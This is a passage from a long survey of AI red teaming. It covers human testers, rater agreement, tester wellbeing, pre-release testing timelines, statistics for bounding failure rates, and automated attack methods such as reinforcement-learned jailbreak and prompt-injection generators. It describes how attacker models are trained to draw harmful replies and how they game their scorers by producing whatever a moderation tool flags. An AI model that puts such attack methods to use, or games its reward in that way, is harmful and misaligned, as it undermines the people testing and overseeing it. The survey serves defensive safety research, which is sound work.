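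| DEF CON contest, 2023 | Refusals and AI training; personal and financial data; passwords | 43% |
| STAR, 2024 | Gender and race bias; racism; medicine | 56% |
| Real conversations flagged by users, 2023 | Advice; software and images; refusals and AI training | 55% |

By this measure, STAR's attacks were slightly more concentrated than the others, but in areas the organisers had chosen, whereas Anthropic's crowd had settled on its own favourites. The DEF CON contestants had a board of challenges, which probably explains much of their interest in personal data. STAR's attacks were spread fairly evenly over the groups it targeted, except those for which the researchers couldn't recruit enough people, such as Asian men. Generated instructions therefore seem to let an organiser choose which part of the range testers cover, without making that part larger.

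The bottom row of the table is more worrying, because advice and recommendations, together with software and images, made up 44% of the conversations that users flagged but less than 1% of those in the three large red-teaming exercises combined. The comparison is a little unfair, since STAR's testers couldn't upload files and users may flag a reply for being useless as well as harmful.

Random instructions also let researchers compare results afterwards without running a new exercise. Weidinger and colleagues found no significant difference in the model's failures by race alone or gender alone. But the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, which a team that tested race and gender separately would have missed.

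However, each added demographic attribute multiplies the number of conversations needed. Four racial groups and two genders make eight combinations. Adding five age bands would make 40, so the researchers would need about five times as many conversations to have the same number for each combination. Testers can also follow only so many instructions at once, and STAR never gave them more than five. Specialists may even do worse with narrow instructions, which stop them from following a hunch.

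More detailed instructions don't always help red teamers find more failures. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reviews 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them using human testers, and finds that instructions varied along thirteen dimensions, including length, examples and time allowed. The researchers then rewrote instructions from five real exercises and gave them to a model, which made 22,500 attacks. Very general and very specific descriptions of the harm both produced more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Including examples was associated with more successful attacks, and defining the harm was associated with fewer. People may respond differently from the model, but organisers shouldn't assume that adding a careful definition to the instructions will help.

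### Who judges the replies

STAR also tested whether it matters who decides that an attack has worked. Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their ratings in writing. When an attack targeted a particular group, the raters normally belonged to that group. For comparison, outsiders also rated some conversations.

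Group members judged that the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a gap that could easily be chance. The paper's text gives overall rates of 45% and 30%, but its tables give 38% or 39% for outsiders, which fits the separate hate speech and stereotype results much better. Matching therefore probably raised the overall rate by six or seven percentage points.

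The two kinds of rater also objected to different things. Group members more often flagged indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when a user said something prejudiced and the chatbot didn't challenge it. Replacing one panel with the other would change which failures a developer learns about, as well as how many. Weidinger and colleagues think the people targeted by hate speech should have priority in judging it. That seems reasonable, but there is no agreed set of correct ratings that could prove it.

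Matching attackers to the group their attacks targeted made no clear difference to how often they succeeded. Testers targeting their own group got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations, and outsiders did so in 29%. A developer who can recruit only a few people from a group would probably do better to have them judge replies than write attacks.

When two raters' scores were at least two steps apart, a third person read the conversation and both explanations, then gave their own rating and reasons. The researchers kept all three ratings. These arbitrators usually found something to agree with in each explanation. The written reasons showed that some disagreements were over questions such as whether a story containing a stereotype "promotes" it, and whether a chatbot is at fault if the attacker tricked it. Organisers can settle such questions by rewriting the rule.

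But people still disagreed a lot. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.50, about the level that Anthropic's reviewers reached in 2022. The judging also took 1,622 hours, slightly more than the 1,614 hours spent on the attacks.

### What the work does to testers

Between June and August 2023, Zhang, Amores and colleagues surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI systems, and interviewed 22 (*AURA*, 2024). They recruited through companies and personal contacts. Only nine of the people surveyed and seven of those interviewed did any red teaming.

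The red teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on such content, usually in stretches of about an hour and a half, while most people in the full sample spent 30 to 40 hours. The full sample reported fair to good sleep on average and rare nightmares, but people with longer exposure tended to sleep worse. The interviews were bleaker, and one person described reading white supremacist blogs to learn their writing style. Zhang and colleagues also found that the better people were at getting harmful replies out of a model, the worse they could feel about themselves. Everyone surveyed had access to professional support such as therapy, but only five of the nine red teamers used it.

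Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that the psychological harm of red teaming is a workplace safety problem. They compare red teaming with other jobs and did no new interviews. Actors who play disturbing characters sometimes carry the role into daily life, and war photographers can be traumatised by documenting what they have seen. Pendse and colleagues also argue that red teamers may feel stress even though they know the chatbot isn't a person. They cite an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual woman. Participants showed bodily signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real, and to a lesser degree even when she communicated only by text.

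They recommend that organisations borrow from these professions, for example by holding debriefings after a session, varying people's assignments and employing former red teamers as support staff. These suggestions are cheap and sensible, but the paper doesn't test them on red teamers.

The evidence that red teamers already suffer trauma comes mainly from the interviews by Zhang's team and press accounts, including an essay by two testers. It shows that the work harms some red teamers, but not what share of them. Anthropic's crowdworkers, by contrast, felt positive about the task in 2022. Selection could bias such results in either direction, because staff surveys miss people who quit in distress, while people with bad experiences may be more willing to give interviews.

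Better evidence has been slow to arrive. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024), a proposal for a research workshop, noted that few if any researchers in the field had studied red teaming itself, and that non-disclosure agreements often hid the practice. Two years later, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) still described psychological research on red teamers as limited. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) reports on design sessions with 15 people who set such tasks, 11 workers and 3 representatives of the platforms that connect them. The groups had conflicting expectations about how to warn workers of the risks beforehand.

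### How organisations run the work

In December 2024 CSET held a workshop for people from universities, government and companies, who agreed that the field had no best practices. They generally agreed that red teaming involves adversarial testing, though CSET notes that some red teamers and researchers think it doesn't always have to. According to CSET's write-up, a company predicts what harm its model might do, then uses that prediction to choose the testers, the scenarios and its response to the results. If the prediction is wrong, the testers may be experts in the wrong subject, or may not resemble the users or criminals they are standing in for.

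CSET suggests always attacking a version of the model without safeguards alongside the protected one, to measure the difference. It also proposes tracking how much testers must alter a prompt to get past each new version. Both would make results easier to compare, although a small edit can take a long time to find.

*Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, an interview study by CSET researchers Ji and Shea-Blymyer presented at DEF CON 34, also describes inconsistent testing and reporting, so the problem had persisted after the workshop.

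Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues based *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) on 26 interviews and their own observation of three public red-teaming events. They ask who gets to define bad behaviour by a model, and whether the public at these events is protected or used as a resource. The research institute Data & Society co-produced the report, and one of its funders, the MacArthur Foundation, highlights two conclusions in a summary titled *Red Teaming for Public Interest AI*. Red teaming can do more good while a system is still in development, and it can teach people what AI tools can't do. The same event may not achieve both aims. A public event full of beginners may be excellent teaching, but it will do little to shape the product if it takes place after release and its report appears months later.

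Other interview studies reach only part of the workforce. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of attack prompts. They based their questions on material the participants had published, to make them less likely to describe an idealised version of their work. This is a good precaution, but it excludes testers whose employers publish nothing. The 15 people interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) included several university researchers in their twenties.

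A large survey of working language-model testers would help a great deal. The nearest recent survey is cited in SANS Institute's *SEC536*, a course page. It found that 61% of 536 security and IT practitioners in 2026 used AI in red-team work, but it does not cover how people test the AI itself.

### What better management could change

Several of these problems have fairly ordinary remedies. An organiser can pay by the hour, keep records of failed attempts, rewrite ambiguous rules and vary the instructions, and STAR shows that most of this is practical with a few hundred people. An employer can also provide warnings and paid recovery time. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out that volunteers and crowdworkers depend on whatever the organisers choose to offer.

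Some remedies conflict with each other. One red teamer interviewed by Zhang's team liked working from a prepared list of prompts because it was reassuring not to have written them. But a tester who only runs other people's prompts won't discover a new kind of attack. Similarly, matching raters to the targeted group means that members of that group read the most hate speech about it. The same interviewee wanted diverse teams but warned that repeatedly seeing insults about oneself can have lasting effects.

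Other limits would remain under the best employer. People need time to read a conversation, can keep only a few instructions in mind, and disagree about what is harmful even after someone clarifies the rules. Good support can shorten exposure or help with recovery, but somebody still has to read the harmful material that a successful red teamer gets a model to produce.

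## Why human testing is slow and leaves gaps

Even with good pay, clear rules and proper support, a red teamer has to read each reply, think about it and write another message. This limits both how quickly a developer learns about a new kind of failure and how many kinds it learns about. A team could work quickly and still miss most failures, so the two limits need separate arguments.

### The argument about speed

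The argument that human testing limits adaptation speed starts from the length of a round:

time for one round = briefing + attacking + judging + fixing + retesting

People do most of the briefing, attacking and judging. Hiring more of them can shorten the attacking and judging, but they still can't judge an attack before someone has made it or retest a fix before it exists. Meanwhile, the developer keeps changing the model and attackers keep inventing new methods. If a round takes too long, its findings may describe a model that nobody uses any more.

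Suppose a round takes 20 working days: two for briefing, five for attacking, five for judging, six for fixing and two for retesting. Twice as many testers and judges would cut this to 15 days, and ten times as many would cut it to 11. Adding even more could not cut it below 10, because briefing, fixing and retesting would still take that long. In practice, a bigger team would also take longer to recruit and brief.

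A whole programme can move faster than the sum of its steps suggests, because different findings can be at different steps at the same time. When Microsoft tested Bing Chat in weekly sprints, engineers could work on one failure while the red teamers looked for the next. But each failure still has to go through the steps in order, and adaptation speed depends on how long that takes.

People spend a lot of time on these steps, and judging can take as long as attacking, as it did in the STAR study. Retesting needs fewer people because much of it is rerunning saved attacks. OpenAI used such regression tests to check that GPT-6 Astra resisted the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods.

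Working hours explain only part of the delay. The biosecurity experts who tested Anthropic's model worked over six months, but their combined hours came to about a month's work for one person. The public report on the 2023 DEF CON contest came out long after the event, partly because the organisers had promised the developers that they would delay it. More testers would not have shortened either delay much.

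Human rounds can be fast. Wallace and colleagues completed one a day in their experiment, but the model was small, the answers were easy to check, and the organisers had a crowd ready to start. A large commercial model takes longer to retrain, and a reply about virology may have to wait for a virologist to check it.

### When testing isn't the slowest step

Faster testing achieves little if the developer then spends a month retraining the model or deciding whether to release it. This is probably the best objection to the argument about speed, and SecureBio's timeline for GPT-6.2 Astra supports it. SecureBio sent preliminary findings four days after it got access, then waited seven days for updated versions, though the developer may have spent some of that time on work unrelated to the findings.

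Governments can also delay a model's release. In June 2026, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI initially offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, as McNeal reported in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that the government would approve access one customer at a time. Faster red teaming would have shortened this delay only if officials were waiting for the results.

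Some fixes are quick. OpenAI took no more than one business day to fix the security flaws that US government testers found in ChatGPT Agent, so finding them almost certainly took longer. Developers rarely publish how long each step takes, so outsiders can't say which is usually the slowest. A dated log of a company's serious findings, from discovery to tested fix, would show which step was slowest at that company.

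The objection may weaken as AI takes over more of the engineering. OpenAI's agents now produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work, according to Fortune (2026). If agents cut the fixing in the invented round from six days to one, the round would take 15 days instead of 20. Briefing, attacking and judging would then account for 80% of the time, up from 60%.

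### How often models change

In the blog post *The Release Clock*, Segreto counted flagship releases from seven large developers. With all seven combined, the average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. There were 24 releases in 2025, so each company averaged about one every 15 weeks.

OpenAI has been faster than that in 2026. It released GPT-5.6 in late June, GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, ten or eleven weeks apart. That is long enough for two rounds of 20 working days. But testers can't use the whole gap, because the new model doesn't exist for part of it and outsiders usually get access only shortly before release.

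In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had allowed six months of testing for GPT-4 and only days for its newer model o3. People involved described less thorough testing and too few resources, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a tester from the same report who thought the company should be getting more cautious as models improved. OpenAI replied that automated testing had made it more efficient, and its head of safety systems said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

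Published testing periods are less clear-cut than the newspaper's comparison suggests. The blogger miclchen collected them in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using an AI model and some spot checks, and asks readers who need certainty to check the original documents.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Testing period |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
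| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, so not all of its work is red teaming. OpenAI and METR gave different lengths for the o3 work, but both were longer than the "days" in the Financial Times report. That figure presumably applied to other testers. The six months for GPT-4 is also hard to compare, because nobody has published how long individual testers had access to the model.

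The testing periods in the table don't decline steadily. METR had less time with o1-preview in 2024 than with GPT-5 a year later, and SecureBio spent 18 days on GPT-6.2 Astra in autumn 2026, from first access to final report. But all the periods are short. miclchen quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of the gravest risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) puts the longest continuous outside access to GPT-5 at two to three weeks, which is at most 15 business days.

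A short access period can prevent a test altogether. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI systems, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the release. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take significant time.

### What kind of access testers get

Some testers told Axios that they had days to test a model where they once had weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). They often share a single usage-capped connection to the model with other testers. A larger team would reach the cap sooner, so under these conditions adding people may not shorten the time spent attacking the model.

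In most cases, companies also choose whether to give outside testers access, and testers can't find failures in a model they don't have. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with the companies. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly not going to give UK AISI their new models to test (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

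One way to give testers more time is to let them start during training. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues for this because a misaligned model could cause harm inside the company before release. Constantin reported in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (2026) that OpenAI agreed to this in September but named no partners and set no terms. OpenAI's principles for assessors, which Constantin described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), include time for the company to fix the problems they find before publication.

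Two months later OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". Altman had promised them employee-like access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes narrower access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI said no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

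Early access gives testers more time, but they spend it on a version that will keep changing, so they have to repeat at least some of the work on the final model. Early access probably helps most with preparation. A team that has already built its experiments and learned how the model tends to behave can use a final week much better than a team starting from nothing.

### How much testing a few thousand hours buys

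Even if a developer solved all these problems and gave its testers as long as they wanted, the testers would cover very little of what users do. Ganguli and colleagues found that crowdworkers could complete at least two sets of five conversations an hour. At ten conversations an hour, their 38,961 attacks took up to about 3,900 hours, or two years of full-time work for one person. At $7.50 to $9.50 a set, the attacks cost roughly $58,000 to $74,000.

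This is cheap for a company that trains large models, and it could easily pay for ten times as much. But the number of attacks is tiny compared with the number of user requests. Popular models handle billions of requests a day (Jones, Tong et al., 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). A service with one billion requests a day would receive 38,961 in less than four seconds, and a failure that happened once in a million requests would happen about 1,000 times a day.

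Statisticians have a simple rule for what a clean test result can establish. Suppose testers try n conversations, chosen at random, and see no failures. If the model's true failure rate is p, the probability of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is the solution to:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which gives 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When the shoe shop retested the false claim of a manager's approval 20 times without a failure, the rule gave a bound of 15%. The exact figure is 14%, so the repaired model could still have been failing about one time in seven.

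To bound a failure rate at one in a million, testers need 3 million random conversations without a failure. At ten an hour, this would take 300,000 hours, or about 150 years of full-time work, and cost $4.5 million to $5.7 million at the 2022 rates. If they saw one failure, the bound would rise to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of conversations, and they would need another 1.7 million without a failure to bring it back to one in a million.

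A rich company could hire 1,500 people and finish the 3 million conversations in about five weeks, but judging them would be a serious problem. If the judges wrongly flagged only one harmless conversation in a thousand, they would raise about 3,000 false alarms, compared with perhaps two or three real failures.

### Why attackers break the bound

The rule of three applies only to conversations that come from the same source as the tests, and attackers don't choose their messages at random. Suppose a model fails only on an odd combination of requests that appears in one in 10 billion ordinary conversations. Three million random tests would almost certainly miss it. The resulting bound, a failure rate below one in a million, would still be correct for ordinary use. But an attacker who works out the combination can trigger the failure whenever they like and tell other people how.

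Counting red-team attempts as the n conversations doesn't help, because red teamers search for failures rather than sampling ordinary use at random. They don't sample possible attacks at random either, since a few people produce most of the attempts, copy each other and repeat what has worked. A thousand failed variations on one trick are good evidence that the trick doesn't work, but very weak evidence about whether other tricks would.

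So the bound is useful for accidents, such as a chatbot giving a harmful answer to someone who asked an innocent question. For deliberate attacks, the time and skill people needed to find a failure are more informative than the number of messages they sent.

### The rising cost of each new kind of failure

A developer also wants to know how many kinds of failure its testers have missed. Suppose failure kind i turns up in a share pᵢ of test conversations. The probability that n conversations all miss it is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the number of kinds that testers should expect to find is:

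expected kinds found = Σ(1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ)

Suppose a model has 40 kinds of failure. Ten of them each occur once in 100 conversations, ten once in 1,000, ten once in 10,000 and ten once in 100,000.

| Conversations | Hours at ten an hour | Expected kinds found | Conversations per additional kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 7 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 17 | 90 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 27 | 910 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 36 | 9,900 |

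Each row of the table takes ten times as much work as the one before and adds at most ten new kinds of failure. The gains shrink because the testers have already found the common failures, so most of their conversations now reveal either no failure or one they already know about.

Real testers can't see the pᵢ, but they can estimate how much remains from the failures they have seen only once. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and the mathematician Alan Turing, is:

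chance that the next conversation reveals a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / n

In the example, testers should expect to have seen about five kinds of failure exactly once after 1,000 conversations. The estimated chance that the next conversation reveals a new kind is therefore 5/1,000, or 0.5%. This is close to the true figure, yet testers still haven't found 23 of the 40 kinds. Very rare kinds add little to the chance of finding a new one, even when there are many of them.

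Red teams could use this estimate more than they do, since it needs only a count of how often each kind of failure has turned up. But it assumes that the model stays the same and that testers keep choosing conversations in the same way. Repetition also makes it too optimistic. If a tester finds a new kind of failure and immediately triggers it again, that kind no longer counts as seen once, so the estimate falls although nobody has explored anything new. Many of the attackers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed kept no organised records, so they couldn't have calculated the estimate.

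### Machines face the same curve

Computer security researchers have much more data on diminishing returns because they have automated the search for bugs for years. A fuzzer is a program that feeds random or randomly altered input to other software until something goes wrong. Böhme and Falk (2020) report in *Fuzzing* that Google had run fuzzers on more than 25,000 machines since 2016 and had found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome.

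Researchers ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 programs, using more than four years of processor time, and calculated how the results would have changed with more machines. With 512 machines instead of one, a fuzzer would have found the same vulnerabilities in under a minute instead of 5 hours and 40 minutes. But finding more vulnerabilities in the same time would have taken exponentially more machines, because each additional vulnerability required multiplying the number of machines, for example by two.

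Böhme and Falk simulated hundreds of machines running together by compressing the timeline of each recorded run, which assumes that machines can share their discoveries instantly and without overhead. Real machines would do somewhat worse. The pattern also had exceptions. For some programs, exponentially more machines brought even less than a steady gain, while for LibXML2 the amount of code the fuzzer reached unexpectedly jumped late in the run.

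The same formula explains their results and the invented table, and it applies whether a person or a machine writes the tests. An automated red teamer that held 100,000 conversations in the time a person took to hold 100 would find about 36 kinds of failure instead of 7, which is about five times as many kinds from a thousand times as many conversations.

The comparison with fuzzers has limits, because people and language models can learn from a reply and reason about what to try next. A new idea can make a whole group of failures easier to find. The table shows the results of doing more of the same kind of search, so a developer who sees few new findings may gain more from changing the testers, the instructions or the method than from buying more hours.

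### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A tester normally sends a message, gets a refusal and records a pass. But the model might comply with the same message once in 10,000 tries, and a single refusal would not reveal that risk. Jones and colleagues try to get more information from each message by estimating its elicitation probability, the chance that it draws the unwanted behaviour. They do this by sampling many replies to the same message, or by calculating how likely the model is to write one particular harmful reply.

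They then concentrate on the messages with the highest probabilities, since these carry most of the risk. Each message with probability p gets a score:

score = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. In theory, and often in the data, the expected highest score among n messages rises linearly with the logarithm of n. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extends it to the number of messages that users will send.

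In the main experiment, a model wrote 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of these requests to forecast how well the most effective of another 10,000 to 90,000 would work. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when the researchers used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they falsely reassure the developer.

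The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were so small that the errors were tiny in absolute terms, but small probabilities matter when a model handles billions of requests.

In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled full replies and checked them for a keyword that a useful answer would contain. They predicted whether the best request would work more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases. They also found that the combined risk from many requests could be high even when no single request worked reliably, so a developer who looked only for reliable jailbreaks would miss this risk.

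This method improves on the rule of three, which can't distinguish a model that would almost never fail from one that came close to failing several times. It also saves human effort, because people write the test messages and a computer can do the repeated sampling. At the 2022 pace, writing 1,000 messages would take people about 100 hours.

The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many messages as the test. Going from 1,000 messages to a billion would extend the line by a factor of a million, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight that far. Like the rule of three, the method also assumes that future messages resemble the test messages. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt, so the forecasts are better suited to large numbers of ordinary users or unsophisticated attackers than to one determined expert.

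### When the model is more capable than the tester

Besides the limits of time and money, people may gradually become less able to fool the models they test. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* by having language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings. The researchers removed the attackers' safety training and had them use four methods that imitate human red teamers. For each of 50 harmful requests, an attack succeeded if any of up to 25 attempts worked.

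The researchers measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success fell quickly once the target scored higher than the attacker. The typical relationship across targets was:

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79

Here logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. An attacker facing a target of equal ability would succeed on about 31% of the requests. To forecast human performance, Panfilov and colleagues assumed a human attacker with a score of 89.8%. With that score, the formula gives the following predictions.

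| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted success rate for the human attacker |
|---|---|
| 62% | 89% |
| 85% | 49% |
| 90% | 30% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.7% |

The direction of this forecast is plausible, but its numbers are weakly supported. The study had no human attackers, and the human score is an assumption. The formula is also very sensitive near the top of the scale. In the last two rows, four points on the test cut the predicted success rate by a factor of about 15. If a few of the test's official answers are wrong, a four-point difference may mean very little.

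Academic ability is an imperfect measure of skill at attacking. An attacker's success correlated more strongly with its scores in social sciences such as psychology than with its scores in science and mathematics, which may mean that persuasion matters more than technical knowledge. That would fit the success of the Melbourne lawyer who topped Gray Swan's rankings. People also learn from one target to the next, whereas the four attack methods stayed the same throughout.

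A target model's test score is also a poor predictor of how well it resists attacks. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues excluded all four when they calculated how well target ability explained vulnerability (R² = 0.83). UK AISI found a much weaker relationship when people attacked leading models. The difference may be partly due to the range of models, since Panfilov and colleagues included some very weak ones.

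The forecast also applies only to attackers whose ability stays fixed, and better tools can improve that ability. Ziegler's contractors broke the story classifier much faster with software that suggested changes. The forecast for an unaided person may not apply to a red teamer who gets help from a model as capable as the target.

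## How automated red teaming works and what it has found

In automated red teaming, programs or models write, try and improve the attacks, while people choose the aims and check some of the results. Most systems repeat four steps. They propose attacks, score the target's replies, select which attacks to keep, and update whatever proposes the next batch.

For the shoe shop, an attacking model could write 1,000 messages from imaginary customers who want a discount. A program reads the assistant's replies and flags any that offer more than 10% off. Suppose it flags 20. The system either shows the attacking model the 20 messages that worked as examples or trains it to write more like them, and 80 of the next 1,000 messages might succeed. This process improves only the attacks, so the shop must also repair its assistant between batches for it to count as iterative red teaming.

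The scoring step needs the most careful checking, because the attacks get better at whatever the scorer rewards. If the shop's program only looks for replies containing "40%", the attacking model can score well by asking what percentage of a boot is leather, even if the reply isn't a real failure.

Automated red teaming systems differ mostly in how they propose attacks and update in response to the results. Some developers prompt or train a model to write test cases. Others use a search that stores a varied set of attacks and repeatedly alters them. In the most ambitious designs, developers train an attacker model and a defender model against each other.

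### Half a million questions

Perez and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, built an early large system of this kind in 2022. The target was a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. The same underlying model, prompted only to list questions one might ask someone, wrote 500,000 test questions. A smaller model, trained on the conversations that Xu's team had collected from crowdworkers, judged whether the chatbot's replies were offensive. About 3.7% of the questions drew an offensive reply, for a total of 18,444 failures.

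Some of those failures were probably not real. If the classifier had wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless replies, about 4,900 of the 18,444 would have been false alarms. Perez and colleagues recommend that when a classifier is unreliable, people or other classifiers check the replies it flags. Failures the classifier misses are a worse problem, because nobody reviews the replies it doesn't flag.

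The researchers then tried to make the questions more effective, and reinforcement learning worked best. This method repeatedly adjusts a model to earn a higher reward, in this case for drawing offensive replies. The most aggressive version succeeded more than 40% of the time. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because training had rewarded asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible. Those questions would have shown a developer the same weakness thousands of times.

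Penalizing the attacker model for straying too far from its original way of writing kept its questions more varied, but fewer of them succeeded. The researchers could also aim the attacker at a particular harm by changing its instructions, which usually took a few minutes. These searches found that the chatbot gave out real hospital phone numbers as its own, recited private training data, and discussed some groups of people more offensively than others. Human testers would need new instructions and more paid hours for each search.

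### Why attackers repeat themselves

An attacker model rewarded only for success has no incentive to find a second trick once the first one works. One remedy is to add a reward for novelty, as *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) does. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that such rewards can encourage variety at first but lose their effect as training continues.

An archive deals with repetition more directly. In a design called MAP-Elites, the organisers lay out a grid, for example with types of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other, and the system keeps the best attack found so far in each square. It alters a stored attack, tries the result, and replaces the attack in a square only if the new one does better there, so one very effective attack can't displace all the others. But somebody has to choose the rows and columns, and the grid won't reveal a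 kind of failure that has no square. The version that *DiveR-CT* discusses also needed attacks written by people to get started.

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) proposed splitting automated red teaming into two steps, generating goals and achieving them. A language model can readily list 200 different things an attacker might want, but its own attempts to get them mostly fail. Reinforcement learning is good at making attempts succeed but bad at keeping them varied. The researchers therefore had a model produce thousands of goals, each with its own yes-or-no test of success, and then used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to achieve whichever goal it received.

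The attacker made several attempts at each goal, and the reward changed after the first:

first attempt: reward = success × similarity to a sample attack × brevity

later attempts: reward = success × novelty × brevity

Because the terms are multiplied, a successful attack that copies an earlier one gets almost no reward. To calculate novelty, the researchers turned each attack into a list of numbers representing its content, removed the part that reflected the goal, and compared the remainder, roughly the attack's style, with that of earlier attempts. Novelty was 1 minus the similarity to the closest earlier attempt. They added the brevity term after finding that the attacker could raise its novelty score by padding its attacks with arbitrary text.

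The table gives their results for jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo. Higher numbers for variety mean less similar attacks.

| How the attacker worked | Variety of attacks | Variety of style | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied a sample, with no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Trained only to draw harmful replies | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Trained with a curiosity reward | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
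| Trained on separate goals | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Trained on separate goals, with novelty of style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

Splitting the job made the attacks considerably more varied and modestly less successful. However, an attack in this table counted as successful if a general moderation tool flagged the reply. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the reply did what the goal had specified, the success rate was 15% for the attacker trained on separate goals and only 3% for the attackers that also had a novelty reward. The attackers had largely produced whatever triggered the moderation tool, regardless of the goals they were given.

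The prompt injection results are better evidence for the method, because the goal's own test was the only measure of success. The full method succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 2% for the untrained attacker, but results varied a lot between training runs. The variety scores are also only a rough guide. For example, the curiosity method's attacks scored respectably but looked much the same to the researchers.

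Automated red teaming can also add variety by testing languages that English-speaking researchers tend to leave out. Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, automated whole conversations in several languages at Amazon. They found up to 195% more safety failures (nearly three times as many) in conversations in other languages than in tests with a single English message. That maximum combines the effects of the language and the longer conversation. A program can switch languages more easily than a human team, which has to find somebody who speaks them.

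### Four rounds without human attackers

All of these systems attacked a model that stayed the same. In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) at Meta instead repaired the target model after every batch of attacks. They started with about 1,700 human-written attack prompts and a 65-billion-parameter target with little safety training.

In each round, the attacker wrote new prompts resembling the ones that had worked before, and the target answered them. Two reward models automatically scored every answer for safety and helpfulness. Before the next round, the attacker was trained on the prompts that had drawn unsafe answers, and the target was trained on answers that were both safe and helpful, which usually excluded flat refusals.

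| Unsafe replies, as scored by the reward model | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the attacker's new prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |
| To saved prompts written by people | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |

The rate on the saved prompts fell by 84.7%. In the second round, the attacker did slightly better than before even though the target had improved, which suggests that the attacker had adapted. Helpfulness fell by 3% to 4% on the researchers' own test and hardly changed on a public one.

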